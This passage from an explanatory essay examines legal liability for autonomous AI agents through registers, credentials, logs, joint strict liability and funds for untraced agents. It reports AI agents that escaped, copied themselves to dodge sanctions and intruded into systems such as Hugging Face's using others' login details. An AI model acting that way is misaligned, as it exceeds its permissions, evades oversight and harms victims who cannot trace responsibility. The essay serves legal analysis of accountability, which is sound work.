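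Under the proposal, an agent would have to register to do business, and a court could seize its money or cancel its registration. An agent whose registration was cancelled would be like a medieval outlaw, because other agents would refuse to deal with it and the companies that run the underlying models would refuse to serve it.

Leibo and his co-authors acknowledge that an agent could evade these sanctions by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, much as a "phoenix company" leaves its debts behind and reappears under another name. They suggest recording which agent created which, and perhaps putting an operator's new agents on probation if a court has sanctioned an earlier one. They also assume that the companies supplying the underlying models can be held to account, which is a much less safe assumption for models that anyone can download. OpenAI expects open-source models to match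 the abilities of its escaped agents soon, and an Anthropic study from October 2026, cited in *Law at the Speed of AI*, suggests that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

A default status could also encourage the abandonment it is meant to address. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) warns that full personhood could become a liability shield, because people could deliberately shift harm onto an agent that supports itself. Owners would have a reason to abandon an agent if it then became responsible for itself. A rule like the one in the Animals Act would remove that incentive by keeping the last owner liable alongside the agent.

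### Human officeholders

Shruti Rajagopalan reaches the opposite conclusion in a 2026 paper, discussed in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. She points out that for two thousand years nonhuman legal persons have worked through human officeholders whom the law can locate, question, prosecute and replace. A Hindu idol can own land, for example, but a human manager looks after it. An AI agent may have nobody in that role.

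Rajagopalan distinguishes agents that one firm both builds and deploys, agents with a separate but known developer and deployer, and agents with no identifiable developer or deployer. She applies agency law, product liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability to each group. All five fail for the last group because no responsible person can be found. Making the agent a legal person would give the claimant a defendant to name, but no representative, no assets and no way to stop the agent.

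She would instead borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking firms. Agents would have to be registered and identifiable, with checks on both requirements, and someone would have to show that money was available to pay claims. Records would cover each agent's whole life, and the authorities could suspend it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an "Autonomy Under Law Architecture" that would apply much the same idea before an agent can act. Its register would tie every AI system to at least one identified legal person, who could have the system's authority withdrawn. An agent with no accountable owner could not register, and organisations would admit only registered agents. An unregistered agent could still do damage, however, and the paper lists participants outside the framework among its limits.

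Naming a person also helps little if they are responsible only on paper. *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026) calls this danger "nominal responsibility" and argues that the law needs a bearer of responsibility before it needs a new legal person. For example, an owner could pay a stranger €500 to appear in the register. The stranger would be easy to find but could neither pay for the damage nor switch off the agent.

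Both sides would cut off a harmful agent that nobody answers for. They differ more over useful agents. Leibo and his co-authors describe an AI system that people trust to settle a certain kind of dispute and that outlives its owner. Shutting it down would harm the people who rely on it. But a court could appoint someone to take it over, as courts sometimes appoint a receiver to run a business in trouble. This would fit Rajagopalan's approach and require no new legal person. A default status would help only if nobody would accept the appointment, and even then it would compensate victims only if the agent had assets.

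### When no single fault explains the harm

The Anthropic incidents also show how known companies can share responsibility. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the test machines were online, and either could have checked. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to prevent another incident, but it does not settle how a court would divide the liability.

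Courts can hold several careless defendants liable even when the victim can't prove which of them caused the injury. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury.

Responsibility is harder to assign if every company was careful. Suppose the developer of the purchasing agent's model releases an update that makes the model more persistent, which most customers want. The wholesaler's instructions are reasonable, and the provider's search tool was safe with the old model, but the tool and the more persistent model together lead the agent into the supplier's server. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, negligence claims against all three companies fail, and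 *Summers* doesn't help because nobody was careless.

Between March and May 2026, IMDA, Singapore's government body for digital technology and media, had a group of lawyers study this kind of problem, including who bears the loss when an agent departs from its instructions despite safeguards.

Joint strict liability, such as the EU's product directive imposes on the provider and the developer, would solve the supplier's problem even here. But the companies may divide the cost according to bargaining power. If the developer's contract passes the whole cost to a small provider, the developer has little reason to test its next update more carefully.

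### Registers, credentials and logs

A register links each agent to a responsible person, much as the European Parliament suggested for robots in 2017. A credential digitally proves which register entry belongs to the agent. Together they would work like a car's number plate, which lets the victim of an accident find the owner without the driver's help.

Arbel and colleagues expect people to evade or ignore a voluntary register. A deceptive agent could present false credentials, and someone buying illegal goods would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Even honest firms may avoid checking, because checks cost money, delay transactions and turn away some customers. The law therefore needs to require people to check the register and to penalize false credentials.

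Even a compulsory register would do little about break-ins, because an intruder does not have to show its registration credential or an A-corp's certificate. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's agents used other people's login details, so a victim who relied on those details would have accused the wrong person.

Logs can help because they record what an agent did whether or not it identified itself. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its logs. An owner who wants to stay hidden won't hand over their own, so the most useful logs are those of the model's developer, the cloud host and the payment company. These companies would have to keep them long enough. Anthropic found its incidents in late July, and the earliest dated from April, so a firm that deleted its logs after 30 days would have missed the earliest ones. Keeping logs for longer reduces privacy, since they also show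 what thousands of innocent customers were doing.

### A fund for untraced agents

If nobody can trace an AI agent's owner, a fund could pay the victim. The usual model is the compensation paid to victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers. In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau pays these claims. All motor insurers must belong to it and share the cost, which they pass on to their customers. EU law requires each member state to have a similar body. The EU's product liability directive also allows member states to set up schemes to compensate people who can't find anyone liable for a defective product, preferably without using public money.

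Under the motor model, EU law lets member states refuse to pay for property damage by an unidentified vehicle unless the same accident also seriously injured someone. Otherwise, a driver who scraped a gatepost could claim that an unknown driver had hit the car. A firm that accidentally wiped its own data could just as easily blame an unknown AI agent. A fund for AI agents would therefore have to demand good evidence of an intrusion or exclude much of the harm that AI agents are likely to do.

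The cost might be modest. If untraced agents did €10 million of damage a year in a country with 200,000 registered agents, the levy would be €50 per agent. But only owners who had registered would pay it. Charging developers and cloud hosts would spread the cost more fairly, because many unregistered agents also use their services.

The fund should be able to recover its payments from an owner who later turns up. Otherwise, owners could hide and use the fund as cheap insurance. The fund would also investigate better than most victims, because 400 claims against the same agent would justify hiring an expert to trace it.

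### The purchasing agent without the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler set up its purchasing agent under a false company name, and nothing the victims can see leads back to it. The measures would then help them in different ways:

| Measure | Seller with the €400,000 contract | Supplier with the €2 million loss | Customer with the €3,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register with compulsory credentials | Finds the wholesaler or refuses the order | Little help, unless the agent showed its credential | Little help |
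| Logs kept by the host and provider | May reveal who placed the order | May lead to the provider and then the wholesaler | Can use what the supplier finds out |
| Joint strict liability of provider and developer | No help, because neither promised to buy the stock | Up to €2 million | €3,000, which EU law may already provide |
| Fund for untraced agents | Probably nothing for an unpaid price | Nothing if the fund copies the motor exclusion | €3,000 if the fund covers lost data |

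The seller can protect itself most easily, by checking the credential before it ships the goods. It then loses at most some time on a false order. Without the check, it may ship the goods and have nobody to sue for the price.

The supplier would benefit most from logs combined with joint liability. If it could identify only the provider from the logs, it could still recover its €2 million without knowing that the wholesaler existed. The provider knows who paid for the subscription, so it could then pursue the wholesaler.

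If the wholesaler had instead downloaded an open-source model and run the agent on its own computer, no provider or cloud host would have logs, and the volunteers who wrote the model would be exempt from the product directive. The customer would depend on the fund, and the supplier would bear the €2 million loss unless the fund also covered damage to business property.
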